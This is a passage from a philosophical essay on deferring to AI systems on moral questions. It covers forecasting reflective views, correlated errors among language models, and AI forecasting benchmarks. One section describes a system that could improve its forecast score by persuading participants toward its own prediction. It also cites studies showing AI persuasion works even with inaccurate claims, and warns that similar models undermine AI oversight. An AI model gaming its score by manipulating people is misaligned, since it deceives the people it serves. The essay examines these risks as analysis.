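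Liu and colleagues doubt that people have a stable set of values for a machine to extrapolate. They argue that people construct their moral views as situations require, so that the wording of a question or a recent event, such as seeing the video of George Floyd's murder, can change them. In their view, no one is ever free of such influences and able to report her true values. A participant's answer on Sunday evening would then partly reflect the circumstances of that evening. Asking again on other days would average out some of these influences, but it wouldn't help if the participant has no stable values.

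### Different routes, different destinations

One committee member visits a dialysis ward, then studies the survival figures, and decides that no statistic could justify turning those patients away. If she had studied the figures first, she might have gone to the ward determined not to let sympathy for the people in front of her outweigh the lives of people she would never meet. She would have had the same information and been equally careful either way.

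Carlsmith discusses this problem in an earlier essay, *On the Limits of Idealized Values*. There are many ways to idealise a person, such as giving her more facts, time, intelligence or experience, and they could lead her to different values. He doubts that any of them is clearly right. She can't choose between them by asking which one her idealised self would prefer, because she would first have to choose a way of idealising herself.

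Hewitt and colleagues provide some evidence about two real ways of reflecting, deliberating with other people and talking to a chatbot. They had 4,088 Americans talk to chatbots, most of them about policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The conversations tended to shift opinion in the same direction as the polls. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left it about the same. Different people took part in the two exercises, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, whether reflection brings political opponents closer together may depend on whether they reflect with each other or with a machine.

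Simulated deliberation could hide this problem, because a researcher who saw only the simulation might conclude that the route makes little difference. In another of Jang and colleagues' experiments, groups of simulated people ended with nearly the same opinions on six of seven questions, whether they had begun all in favour, evenly split or all against. On five of the seven, the real public's opinion lay outside the range of the groups' final opinions.

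A better version of the proposal would have the system forecast a person's view along many routes. If nine out of ten reasonable routes lead the committee member to reject the rule, she has a good reason to reject it now. If the routes divide evenly, there is no single view that she would accept on reflection. A perfect forecaster who didn't know which route she would take could do no better than give rejection a probability of 0.5, for a Brier score of 0.25. A bad Brier score could therefore mean either that the system is poor or that the question has no settled answer. Researchers could start to tell these apart by sending similar people along different routes. They would still have to decide which routes are reasonable, and this is partly a moral question when, for example, they must decide whether a visit to the ward is information or emotional pressure.

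### Predictions that come true through persuasion

A system that talks to people can help bring about the opinions it has predicted, whereas a weather forecaster can't change the weather. Suppose a participant has a 30% chance of turning against the rule if left alone, but the system predicts 90%. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57, which is poor, since lower is better. If it can then talk to her and raise the true chance to 90%, its expected score falls to 0.09, even though it is no better at predicting what she would think if left alone.

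AI systems are already persuasive enough for this to matter. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including elite competitive debaters, in text conversations about British policy. Among participants who initially opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

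Moral opinions can change in the same way. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, in which one person must die to save several others. After reading a language model's counterargument, 32% reversed their judgment about diverting the trolley with a switch, and 37% about pushing someone off a footbridge. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that models with a built-in moral outlook shifted users' moral inclinations. When the model stressed duties and prohibitions, the shift also made users more likely to reject new policies.

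The obvious safeguard is to keep the system out of the deliberation and have people write the briefing material. The hospital could also wait several months before recording the final answers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. A delay would therefore remove much of persuasion's effect, though it might also remove some of what people had learned from good arguments.

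These precautions are harder to keep up once many people use the same AI system every day. Participants might have discussed hospital policy with it for months before the organisers recorded their first answers. The system could then predict their considered views very well because it had helped to form them. To check for this, researchers would need a comparison group that hadn't used the system, and such people may become hard to recruit.

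### Could everyone reflect well and still be wrong?

The value of a perfect forecast depends on what makes moral claims true. On Firth's theory, what is right is whatever the ideal observer would approve of, so a machine that predicted the observer's reactions perfectly would never be mistaken about ethics. The proposal is also strong on versions of constructivism that start from a person's own commitments, because working out what she would accept on reflection is close to working out what is true for her.

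If moral realism is true, people could reflect as well as possible and still be wrong. Forethought points out that careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent, so a person who starts with mistaken moral beliefs may keep them. Someone who begins with no concern for foreigners, for example, could build a perfectly coherent morality that leaves them out. *Justice After Identity* similarly argues that a discriminatory policy's current popularity wouldn't make it just, and treats people's preferences as evidence but not as the final standard. A realist can treat reflective endorsement the same way, though it is better evidence than first reactions because reflection tends to remove factual mistakes, haste and self-interest.

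*Position* (2026) objects to coherent extrapolated volition on similar grounds. If an idealised humanity would approve of some well-meant deception, a machine following the proposal would deceive people. The paper favours fixed requirements, including honesty, that no forecast of what people would want can override. Suppose the hospital's system predicted that, after long reflection, the members would approve of hiding the bed rule from patients. A member who thinks honesty is binding could reasonably refuse to act on the forecast. Perhaps she should also become a little less sure of her view, if she has good reason to think the reflection would be sound and nobody would have talked her out of it.

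A committee that adopts such a forecast is engaging in impure moral deference, because it relies on the machine for a fact about its own members. Many people who would refuse to take a moral view from a machine might accept this, because the views would still be their own, but better informed.

The same feature limits how much the committee can gain. A Go program trained to predict what professionals would play after a day's analysis would probably beat one trained to predict their moves after a minute, but its target would still be the play of professionals with a day to think. Likewise, a system earns no credit on the hospital's test for being wiser than the participants are after their weekend.

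## Does agreement among AI systems count as evidence in ethics?

The hospital committee could ask several AI systems instead of one. Suppose five systems from five companies all call the rule about beds unfair. Their agreement seems harder to dismiss than one system's answer, and unlike a forecast of the members' own views, it could show them something they would never have thought of. In many subjects, such agreement is excellent evidence. If five people add up a long bill separately and all get £418.37, the total is almost certainly right, because there are thousands of ways to get the sum wrong and they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

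### When a majority is wiser than its members

Whether a rule is fair is usually a yes-or-no question, so any two judges who get it wrong will agree with each other. A majority can still be much more reliable than its members, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the chance of that is

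10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.84.

Three of the five judges can be right in ten different combinations, and four can be right in five. A unanimous verdict is more reliable still. All five judges are right 16.8% of the time and all five are wrong only 0.2% of the time. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a unanimous verdict is therefore right nearly 99% of the time.

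With judges who are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority worse.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

A committee that polls several AI systems can't tell from the votes alone whether the systems are usually right or usually wrong. On yes-or-no questions, two independent judges who are each right 70% of the time agree in 0.49 + 0.09 = 58% of cases, and two who are each right 30% of the time agree equally often. The committee therefore needs some other reason to think the systems do better than chance before it counts their votes. For example, a doctor in 1955 who asked his colleagues whether to hide terminal diagnoses from patients would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

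### Five systems that count as one and a half

Condorcet's result also requires independent errors. If n judges are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, averaging their verdicts reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent judges would:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Five judges count as five independent judges when the correlation ρ between them is 0, as about 1.5 (5/3.4) when it is 0.6, and as one when it is 1. Adding judges hardly helps when ρ is 0.6, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand systems would count as fewer than 1.7.

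Suppose that all five systems repeat an answer from a common source on 60% of questions and judge independently on the other 40%. The source and each system are right 70% of the time. The correlation is then 0.6. All five systems are right on 48.7% of questions and all five are wrong on 18.1%, so a unanimous verdict is right about 73% of the time, compared with nearly 99% if the systems always judged independently and 70% for a single system.

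### What AlphaGo Zero had in common with human players

Go has standard corner sequences, called joseki, that professionals worked out over generations. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, but Silver and colleagues recorded it playing several of these sequences during training. At one stage, its most frequent corner sequence was an invasion also common among professionals. It later preferred a variation that professionals hadn't known. It also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them surprisingly late.

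The program's rediscoveries are therefore good evidence that the professionals' sequences were sound. The program and the professionals shared the rules of Go and the aim of winning, but these determine whether a sequence is good or bad. The program could not have picked up a sequence merely because it was fashionable among Go teachers. The sequences it dropped were also informative, because its results gave people a reason to take the change seriously.

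Two self-taught programs may still not be independent. If KataGo and another program share a blind spot and both rate a large ring of stones as safe, their agreement is only weak evidence that the stones are safe.

Language models are much less independent of one another. Rival companies train them on overlapping collections of web pages and books, then tune them on ratings from people who tend to reward similar kinds of answers. Some models also learn from text that other models wrote. If a moral opinion is common in those sources, all five of the committee's systems can learn it, whether or not it is true.

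### Could a machine learn ethics from nothing?

A moral counterpart to AlphaGo Zero would have to learn without human moral judgments. Its designers could try to remove them from the training text, but words such as "cruel", "steal" and "generous" combine description with moral judgment. A system trained without such words might not understand the committee's question.

Researchers could instead build a simulated world where agents trade, share food, make promises and cheat, and let them learn by playing against each other. If the agents came to keep their promises without having read anything about promises, that would resemble AlphaGo Zero's discovery of joseki. But it would show only that keeping promises helps agents with those goals in that world. In a slightly different world, the same training might teach stronger agents to rob weaker ones, and it would be equally successful by the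 program's own measure.

As with a simulated hospital, somebody would have to decide what counts as winning, such as each agent's own gains, the group's total or the position of the worst off. The system might not depend on what people think about particular cases, but it would depend completely on the moral judgment of whoever chose its objective. Running the experiment with several objectives could still be useful. If agents learned to keep promises under all of them, the case for keeping promises would not depend on which objective was correct.

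Forethought raises a different worry about systems too unlike us: an AI that can't feel pain might not see what is bad about it. One answer in the piece is that systems trained on human data will probably pick up human intuitions. That may make their verdicts more sensible, but it also makes their agreement with us and with each other less surprising.

### How often models make the same mistake

On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how far models share their errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at what happens when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were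 42% and 13%. (These percentages are not correlations, so they can't go into the formula for the effective number.)

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

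Random picking is a rather weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two strangers may fall for the same trick question. If the answer key contains mistakes, two models that are both right will also count as sharing an error, and this will happen most often to the best models. So the figures probably exaggerate how much the models have in common.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because they are usually right. On yes-or-no questions, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would agree in 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of cases. If two models with that accuracy agree in 91% of cases, they are halfway from 82% to 100%, so their similarity is 0.5. The paper's own measure extends this idea to questions with more options and accounts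 for the models' confidence.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions seemed to explain little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. They warn that a jury of AI models could lose its independence just when people come to rely on AI to catch errors they can no longer spot themselves.

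Models also give similar replies when there is no right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and scored how close the replies were in meaning. Replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where identical replies score 1. The researchers suggest shared data or training on other models' output as possible causes, but companies keep the details of their training secret.

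In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Even among replies that expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Nobody had measured how similar people's replies would be. But when Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Many people would make the same comparison, and a metaphor isn't a moral verdict, but a committee that consulted all 15 models would have been wrong to count the river comparison as 15 separate ideas.

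### Moral verdicts from different companies and countries

AI models often agree closely on moral questions. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), ten models from nine American and Chinese companies repeatedly chose which of two people was morally better, with each person described by two past acts. The researchers turned each model's choices into Elo ratings for 160 such descriptions. The correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.94, and the lowest was 0.90.

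Much of this agreement was on easy comparisons, where people mostly agreed with the models too. But five comparisons set a person who had done something exceptionally good and something slightly wrong against a person who had done two small good deeds. The 25 human participants chose the first person 62% of the time, while all ten models rated the first person higher every time. Ten people drawn at random from a population split 62 to 38 would all take the same side less than 1% of the time.

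One explanation is that the models had learned which way people lean. In each of the five comparisons, between 56% and 72% of people favoured the first person. If every model learned that leaning and gave it as its verdict, a vote of ten models to none may contain no more information than the original human majority. The ratings could also make the models look more decisive than they were, since a slight preference for the first person would count the same as a strong one.

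On other contested questions, models disagree. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, put 100 scenarios to five American and Chinese models, and all five gave the same verdict on 79. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.78 overall but 0.08 on the other 21. The second score was bound to be low because it covers only the scenarios on which the models disagreed. Those scenarios included pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torture to find a bomb, harmless violations of taboos, and gene editing, all of which philosophers also dispute. When the models reasoned for longer, they disagreed somewhat less, though the difference could be due to chance.

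Madur suspects that the models had partly memorised textbook answers. Nobody else checked the scenarios, but the pattern fits that suspicion, since the models agreed and disagreed in the same places as the textbooks. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) similarly found, using 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, that models matched people's judgments closely when people largely agreed, whereas the committee is asking because its own members disagree.

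Agreement among AI systems would be stronger evidence if they reached it through different reasoning. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared three leading American models with human annotators on 500 cases. Any two models gave the same verdict about 91% of the time, and any two people about 88%. In everyday cases where they judged the action wrong, the models and people also chose the principles at stake, such as harm or a broken promise. The overlap between two judges' choices, measured as the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose, was 0.69 for two models, 0.42 for two people, and 0.35 for a person and a model.

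The people agreed on verdicts almost as often as the models did, but gave more varied reasons. When three systems give the same verdict for the same reasons, there is reason to suspect that they are repeating a single source. Shared reasons don't prove this, because the reasons a model states may not be what produced its verdict, and good judges could share a reason because it is the right one.

Models from different countries may not be much more independent than models from different companies. *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* (2025) reports that Chinese and Western models both tend to put truth above loyalty and the community above the individual. If the two groups had learned this ranking from separate traditions, their agreement would be some evidence that it is more than a local habit. However, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) casts doubt on how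 separate the traditions within a model are. Its 13 models gave different moral judgments when the language of the question changed, but they generally did best in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese sources. Asking a model a question in Chinese apparently doesn't make it judge as a Chinese person would.

Some studies find larger differences between companies. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models from six companies on 27 dilemmas and found that each company's models had a distinct ethical pattern. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies give different weight to values such as care, loyalty and authority. These differences mean that the systems aren't copies of each other, but they are compatible with the high correlations in Zhang and colleagues' study, because two models can rank most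 people the same way and still give loyalty different weight.

The study of moral foundations also found that each provider's larger models were further from the views of a representative sample of Americans. This could be because larger models reason better and so avoid common moral mistakes, or because the models share a quirk that grows with scale.

### Would better reasoners end up agreeing?

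The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the optimist's case in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. The post proposes that human philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of their conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, and so on. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce. If different models were reaching the truth, the post argues, we should expect them to converge, so we could trust them on the subjects where they do.

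AI systems can also agree because they share a mistake, so the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely their agreement is if the verdict is true than if it is false. Suppose there is a 90% chance that all five systems will call the committee's rule unfair if it is unfair, and an 80% chance that they will do so if it is fair, because they tend to side with whoever seems vulnerable. A member who began undecided should then become only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) = 53% confident that the rule is unfair. If the 80% chance were instead 5%, she should become 95% confident.

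The grading scheme could make false agreement more likely. If every system's line of graders goes back to the same few philosophers, a bias in their idea of good reasoning could reach all the systems. Using separate groups of philosophers with different outlooks would reduce this risk.

The post admits that ethical views may never converge. Perhaps the ideal Kantian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian, and greater skill would only move them further apart. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this is far from obvious, and compares ethics to biology, where people who are competent enough can see that the theory of evolution is true. But biologists also had fossils as evidence, and ethics has nothing quite equivalent.

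The influential moral philosopher Derek Parfit hoped that people's moral views would converge. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories support the same principles. One comes from Kant, one bases morality on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and one judges rules by their consequences. He compared their defenders to people climbing the same mountain on different sides. He also claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant non-moral facts, used the same moral concepts, had thought carefully about the arguments and were free from distorting influences. He accepted that if people would still disagree deeply under those conditions, it would be hard to claim that we can recognise moral truths.

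Nobody has ever been in Parfit's ideal conditions. AI systems might meet some of them better than people can, since a system can know more facts and work through more arguments. But training a system to give answers that raters like looks very much like a distorting influence. And if we call an influence distorting just because it leads people to the wrong answer, we make Parfit's claim true by definition.

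Even agreement in good conditions might have nothing to do with moral truth. Sharon Street argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) that natural selection favoured ancestors who cared for their children, and would have done so whether or not an independent moral truth supported it. This is enough to explain why people nearly everywhere think parents should look after their children. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains why people hold a belief without assuming that the belief is true. A debunking argument is easier to make about language models, because we know they learned from human writing and human ratings, which could by itself explain why they agree.

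But beliefs with a shared origin can still be reliable. People agree about where the trees are because they all inherited eyes, which evolved to be accurate because mistakes about trees were dangerous. The debunker will answer that mistakes about independent moral truths did our ancestors no such harm. Bentham's Bulldog replies that evolution could have given people a general ability to reason, which then allowed them to discover philosophical truths that had never helped anyone survive. Both explanations are possible, and they could each be right about different moral beliefs.

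Street's debunking argument is aimed at moral realism, and she is a constructivist herself. If moral truths depend on people's own commitments, a system trained on a great deal of human writing has at least been trained on relevant evidence. Five such systems could still be wrong about those commitments in the same way, perhaps because people who write a lot online are unlike everyone else. In any case, a debunking argument gives the committee a reason to stay about as confident as it was before it asked the systems, but doesn't show that their verdict is false.

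### Agreement that would be hard to explain away

For agreement among AI systems to be informative, the systems should have learned from different data. Researchers could train one system only on text from before 1955 and let it study what dying patients had written about their last months. If it concluded that doctors should tell patients the truth, it would have reached the modern view without reading any modern author, and against much of the medical opinion in its training data. The result would be even more convincing if a system trained on another culture's writings agreed. Such systems would have much less text to learn from, so they might reason worse than ordinary ones.

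Agreement would also be stronger evidence if the systems used different methods. One system could generalise from people's verdicts on thousands of cases. Another could work out, without seeing any verdicts, which rule patients would choose if they didn't know whether they would be old, young or on dialysis. A third could look for the rule that leaves the fewest serious complaints. If all three rejected the committee's rule, it could be right only if three quite different procedures had each gone wrong. Parfit's argument about the mountain relies on agreement of this kind, though a critic could object that philosophers had adjusted the three theories he compares to fit the same intuitions.

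Agreement among AI systems would be the strongest evidence when training did not favour their conclusion, just as a witness is more believable when she testifies against her own interest. Raters may well prefer answers that are sympathetic to people with long-standing illnesses. If so, five verdicts in favour of the kidney patients would be weak evidence, and five verdicts that the rule is fair should count for more. To use this test properly, the committee would need to know which answers the raters had rewarded, which companies rarely publish. An unexpected verdict could also come from a flaw in a method that all the systems share, as with KataGo's rings.

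The committee can learn from ordinary systems when they disagree. Systems that share so much training data and tuning are likely to give the same verdict whether or not it is true, so a three-to-two split suggests that their shared training doesn't settle the question. If there is a single right answer, at least two of them are wrong. Under Lange's rule, disagreement between comparable authorities is a reason to withhold deference, and the committee could apply that rule without knowing which systems are wrong.

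## Does success on checkable questions carry over to moral ones?

If five AI systems split three to two over the hospital's bed rule, the committee could look for the system with the best record on checkable questions, those that an observation, a proof or a later event can settle. That record might support a modest claim or an ambitious one. The modest claim is that many moral disputes contain checkable parts, and that a system with a good record on those parts has earned deference on them. The ambitious claim is that the record also gives people a reason to trust the system on the remaining moral question.

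### Taking the hospital's question apart

The question of whether the rule is fair contains at least five smaller ones.

| Part | Example | How people could score an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Survival forecasts | How many kidney patients would survive with a bed? | Compare the forecasts with what happens to patients who get beds |
| Effects on behaviour | Would a lottery make some families go elsewhere? | Run trials or compare hospitals, which gives a partial answer |
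| Legal facts | Does disability law forbid the survival score? | Look at court rulings, where there are any |
| Validity of the argument | Does "the rule is unfair" follow from the premises? | Check each step, by hand or with a program |
| Weighing of values | How many lives are equal chances worth? | No agreed method |

Even survival forecasts can be hard to score. In the committee's invented example, the present rule gives kidney patients no beds during a shortage, so nobody finds out how many would have survived with one. The hospital has to use results from quieter weeks, when those patients do get beds, and hope that survival would be similar during a shortage. A court ruling settles what the law requires but not whether the law is just. A valid argument can also start from a false premise. Adding the premise "Any rule that lowers someone's chances because of an illness is unjust" would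 make the case against the survival score valid, but the members mainly disagree about whether to accept that premise.

The checkable parts of a moral question can still decide it. If the invented shortage, with 40 patients and 20 beds, happened ten times, the hospital's own forecasts are that the present rule would save 170 lives and a lottery would save 130. The members decide they would accept up to 35 more deaths to give everyone an equal chance. The lottery would result in 40 more, so they keep the present rule.

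Then a system with a better record forecasts that 78% of kidney patients would survive with a bed, not 60%. Under the present rule they still get no beds, because the middle-aged patients have an 80% chance, and the rule still saves 170 lives. But the lottery gives half of the kidney patients a bed, so it now saves 45 + 40 + 39 + 15 = 139 lives. That is only 31 fewer than under the present rule, so the members should switch to the lottery, although their moral views haven't changed.

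Suppose the system also forecasts that, under a lottery, some families would take their relatives to a more distant hospital and six more patients would die as a result. The lottery would then result in 37 deaths, and the present rule would come out better after all.

The figure of 35 lives is the members' own moral judgment, and it determines how much the forecasts matter. If they had said 50, they would have chosen the lottery under all three forecasts, and if they had said 20, they would have kept the present rule under all three.

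Relying on the system for these forecasts is impure moral deference, which few people object to. But the committee should ask for the forecasts and the weighing of values separately. A system that answers "the rule is unfair" has combined the two, and an excellent record on the forecasts could lead members to trust the weighing too.

### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

Forecasting contests are the best public records of AI judgment on questions whose answers nobody could have looked up. *ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, and expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model of the time.

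By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. On questions that a program generates from economic, financial and similar data, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. But the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares machines that keep improving with human forecasts made two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and plans a new round with human forecasters this autumn.

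The forecasting platform Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as this summer's more than nine times out of ten. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In September, an AI won a separate contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

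These results may overstate how well the machines forecast. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and entrants can usually see the crowd's current estimate, which is often a betting price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on these questions and that none demonstrably beat it. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they didn't, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The best entries have research tools that the baseline models lack, so they would probably score above 51.5 without a price. But the hospital has no market price for questions about its kidney patients.

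The hospital does have thousands of past patients. Hindustan Times describes how forecasting companies give an AI only the data available at some past date and ask it about events that have since happened. They can then change its instructions and run it again on the same questions, which gives forecasting some of the repeatability of chess. A hospital could test a system in the same way on last winter's admissions. It would need to, because a good record of predicting elections and interest rates is little evidence that a system would predict well in intensive care.

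Forecasts about behaviour deserve less trust. "How many patients will die if we adopt a lottery?" is a conditional question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Even a correct answer may not tell the committee whether a lottery would cause deaths. If overcrowded hospitals are the ones that adopt lotteries, more patients will die in hospitals with lotteries even if the lotteries do no harm. The institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI separates causes from such correlations, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

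So the modest claim is sound, provided the system's track record covers the same kind of question. A hospital might soon have good reason to prefer a tested system's survival forecasts to its doctors' estimates, while treating the system's predictions about families as informed guesses.

### Could the best forecaster be the best moral judge?

People often extend their trust from things they can test to things they can't. In the Forethought post on AI and philosophy, Bentham's Bulldog gives the example of stars that have moved beyond the edge of the visible universe. We know they still exist, though nobody will ever observe them again. A reader's comment on the post explains that, according to well-tested physics, the edge depends only on how fast things move away from us and how fast light can reach us, so nothing happens to a star when it crosses. The reader thinks ethics is no different.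 But the conclusion about the stars follows from the same physics that people tested, whereas no theory that people have tested on survival rates also implies that equal chances are worth 35 lives.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies advanced AI, has proposed a way to extend trust without such a theory. Bentham's Bulldog calls it arguably the most promising plan for getting AI to do philosophy. Developers would train superintelligent systems on different "epistemic constitutions", or broad rules of reasoning. These might differ on how much weight to give intuitions, whether to trust reactions to particular cases or general principles, and how much accuracy to give up for a simpler theory. The developers would then see which constitutions did best on checkable questions in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the systems trained on those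 constitutions uncheckable questions, including moral ones, and trust the answers.

This selection helps more when the two skills are more strongly correlated. Suppose developers train 100 systems, both skills follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is r. The system with the best checkable record will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on checkable questions and 2.5r above it on moral ones. If r is 0.8, its average moral skill is 2 standard deviations above the mean, which is higher than that of about 98% of the systems. If r is 0.1, it is a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, which is higher than that of only about 60%.

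Nobody can measure r directly without a way to score moral answers. Developers could measure something similar by choosing the constitutions that do best on mathematics and physics, then testing them on forecasting. If the constitutions that did best in one field also did best in others, it would be more plausible that they had a general skill that applied to ethics too. So far, success has not always carried over even between similar kinds of forecast. AI systems did worse on conditional questions, and Astral Codex Ten adds that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

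*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, suggests another reason for caution. It attributes the machines' success mainly to speed and capacity. An AI can do a week of human research in half an hour and base nearly every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before, so it needs less of the hard-to-quantify judgment that people use as a shortcut. This method is very useful for predicting deaths, but the committee can't look up how often similar rules have turned out to be unfair. Weighing lives against equal chances may depend on the kind of judgment that the best forecasting systems do without.

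### Different domains and bad starting points

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good reasoning may differ between domains. In checkable fields, it may mostly consist of finding simple theories that fit the data. Suppose the winning constitution strongly favors simplicity, which helped it succeed in physics. Its advice to the committee might be that only the number of lives saved matters, because one value is simpler than four. Perhaps morality is that simple, but success in physics is hardly evidence that it is.

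The test might also fail to select for what matters most. Imagine two systems with the same constitution, except that one treats strong reactions to unfairness as reliable and the other treats them as bias. They would make the same predictions about elections and prove the same theorems, so they would get the same scores, but they could give the committee opposite answers. Similarly, KataGo probably had trouble with large rings of stones because its training didn't select for handling them.

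Bad starting points are a separate problem, because even perfect reasoning may not correct them. Bentham's Bulldog replies that training a superintelligence might produce fairly accurate intuitions, since many human errors come from known biases, such as neglecting the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. This is probably the best argument for carry-over. Someone who feels much the same about 20 deaths as about 2,000 will make mistakes in both forecasting and ethics, and a system that handles large numbers well in one may do so in the other. But a person can think that foreigners' lives don't matter without miscalculating anything, so skill with numbers may not correct every bad intuition.

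In the post, Bentham's Bulldog mainly replies to both objections that if we can't trust systems on philosophy when their rules of reasoning have proved extremely accurate elsewhere, it's hard to see what could assure us that an AI had the right answers. This is a good reason to try the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan works. A patient may be wise to take an untested treatment if it's the only one possible, but would still have no reason to feel confident that it will work.

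However, the committee's own members are just as untested on moral questions as the machine is. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and that even if it fell short, it would probably get closer than humans. Someone who agrees that AI would get closer could prefer the machine's moral judgment without being sure of it. The machine's record is relevant when the members find that it has corrected a confusion about probabilities, but it gives them much less reason to defer when they share all the machine's facts and follow its argument, yet reject its starting point.

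One commenter on Forethought's post objects that people can do more than extrapolate from checkable fields. The commenter argues that if moral reasoning differs from scientific reasoning in ways that matter, we can try to identify the differences and adjust for them. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the plan should probably also require the systems to answer correctly in uncheckable cases where we are confident of the right answer.

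### Moral questions that people have settled

Whether slavery is wrong is an obvious but poor test question. A language model has been trained on countless condemnations of slavery, so it can answer correctly without being able to judge anything. If a wise system and one that only repeats its training text each have a 99% chance of passing, a pass doesn't help distinguish them. A failure would still be a good reason to reject a system.

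Test writers could disguise the cases. Without mentioning slavery, they might describe an invented society in which people inherit their grandparents' debts and must work for the lender until they have repaid them. A system that only repeated familiar phrases might miss the resemblance to slavery. But a system could pass by recognising the resemblance and applying the usual verdict. That would show that it can extend a view people already hold, but not that it could have reached the view itself.

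The commenter also objects that someone has to decide which answers are right. A panel of plantation owners in 1850 would have been confident about slavery too, and every abolitionist would have failed their test. The commenter suggests also asking whether the basic rules a system follows are plausible in themselves. That would help with a system that openly favoured its maker's customers, but the plantation owners would have found their own rules plausible.

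Forecasting contests avoid memorised answers by asking about the future. Metaculus (2026) points out that nobody can train a model on the answers to its benchmark, because they don't exist yet. A moral test of that kind could take generations, because researchers would have to wait for opinion to change. They could instead train a model only on old texts and test it on changes in opinion that have already happened.

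### Models that have read only the past

*ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) is an early attempt to turn moral change into a set of tasks for machines, using nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models based on it. In one task, PG-Predict, a system must anticipate moral progress. In the other two, it must keep up with people's values as they change and manage the feedback between AI and human values. The aim is to keep AI systems from preserving the moral blind spots of the time in which they were trained.

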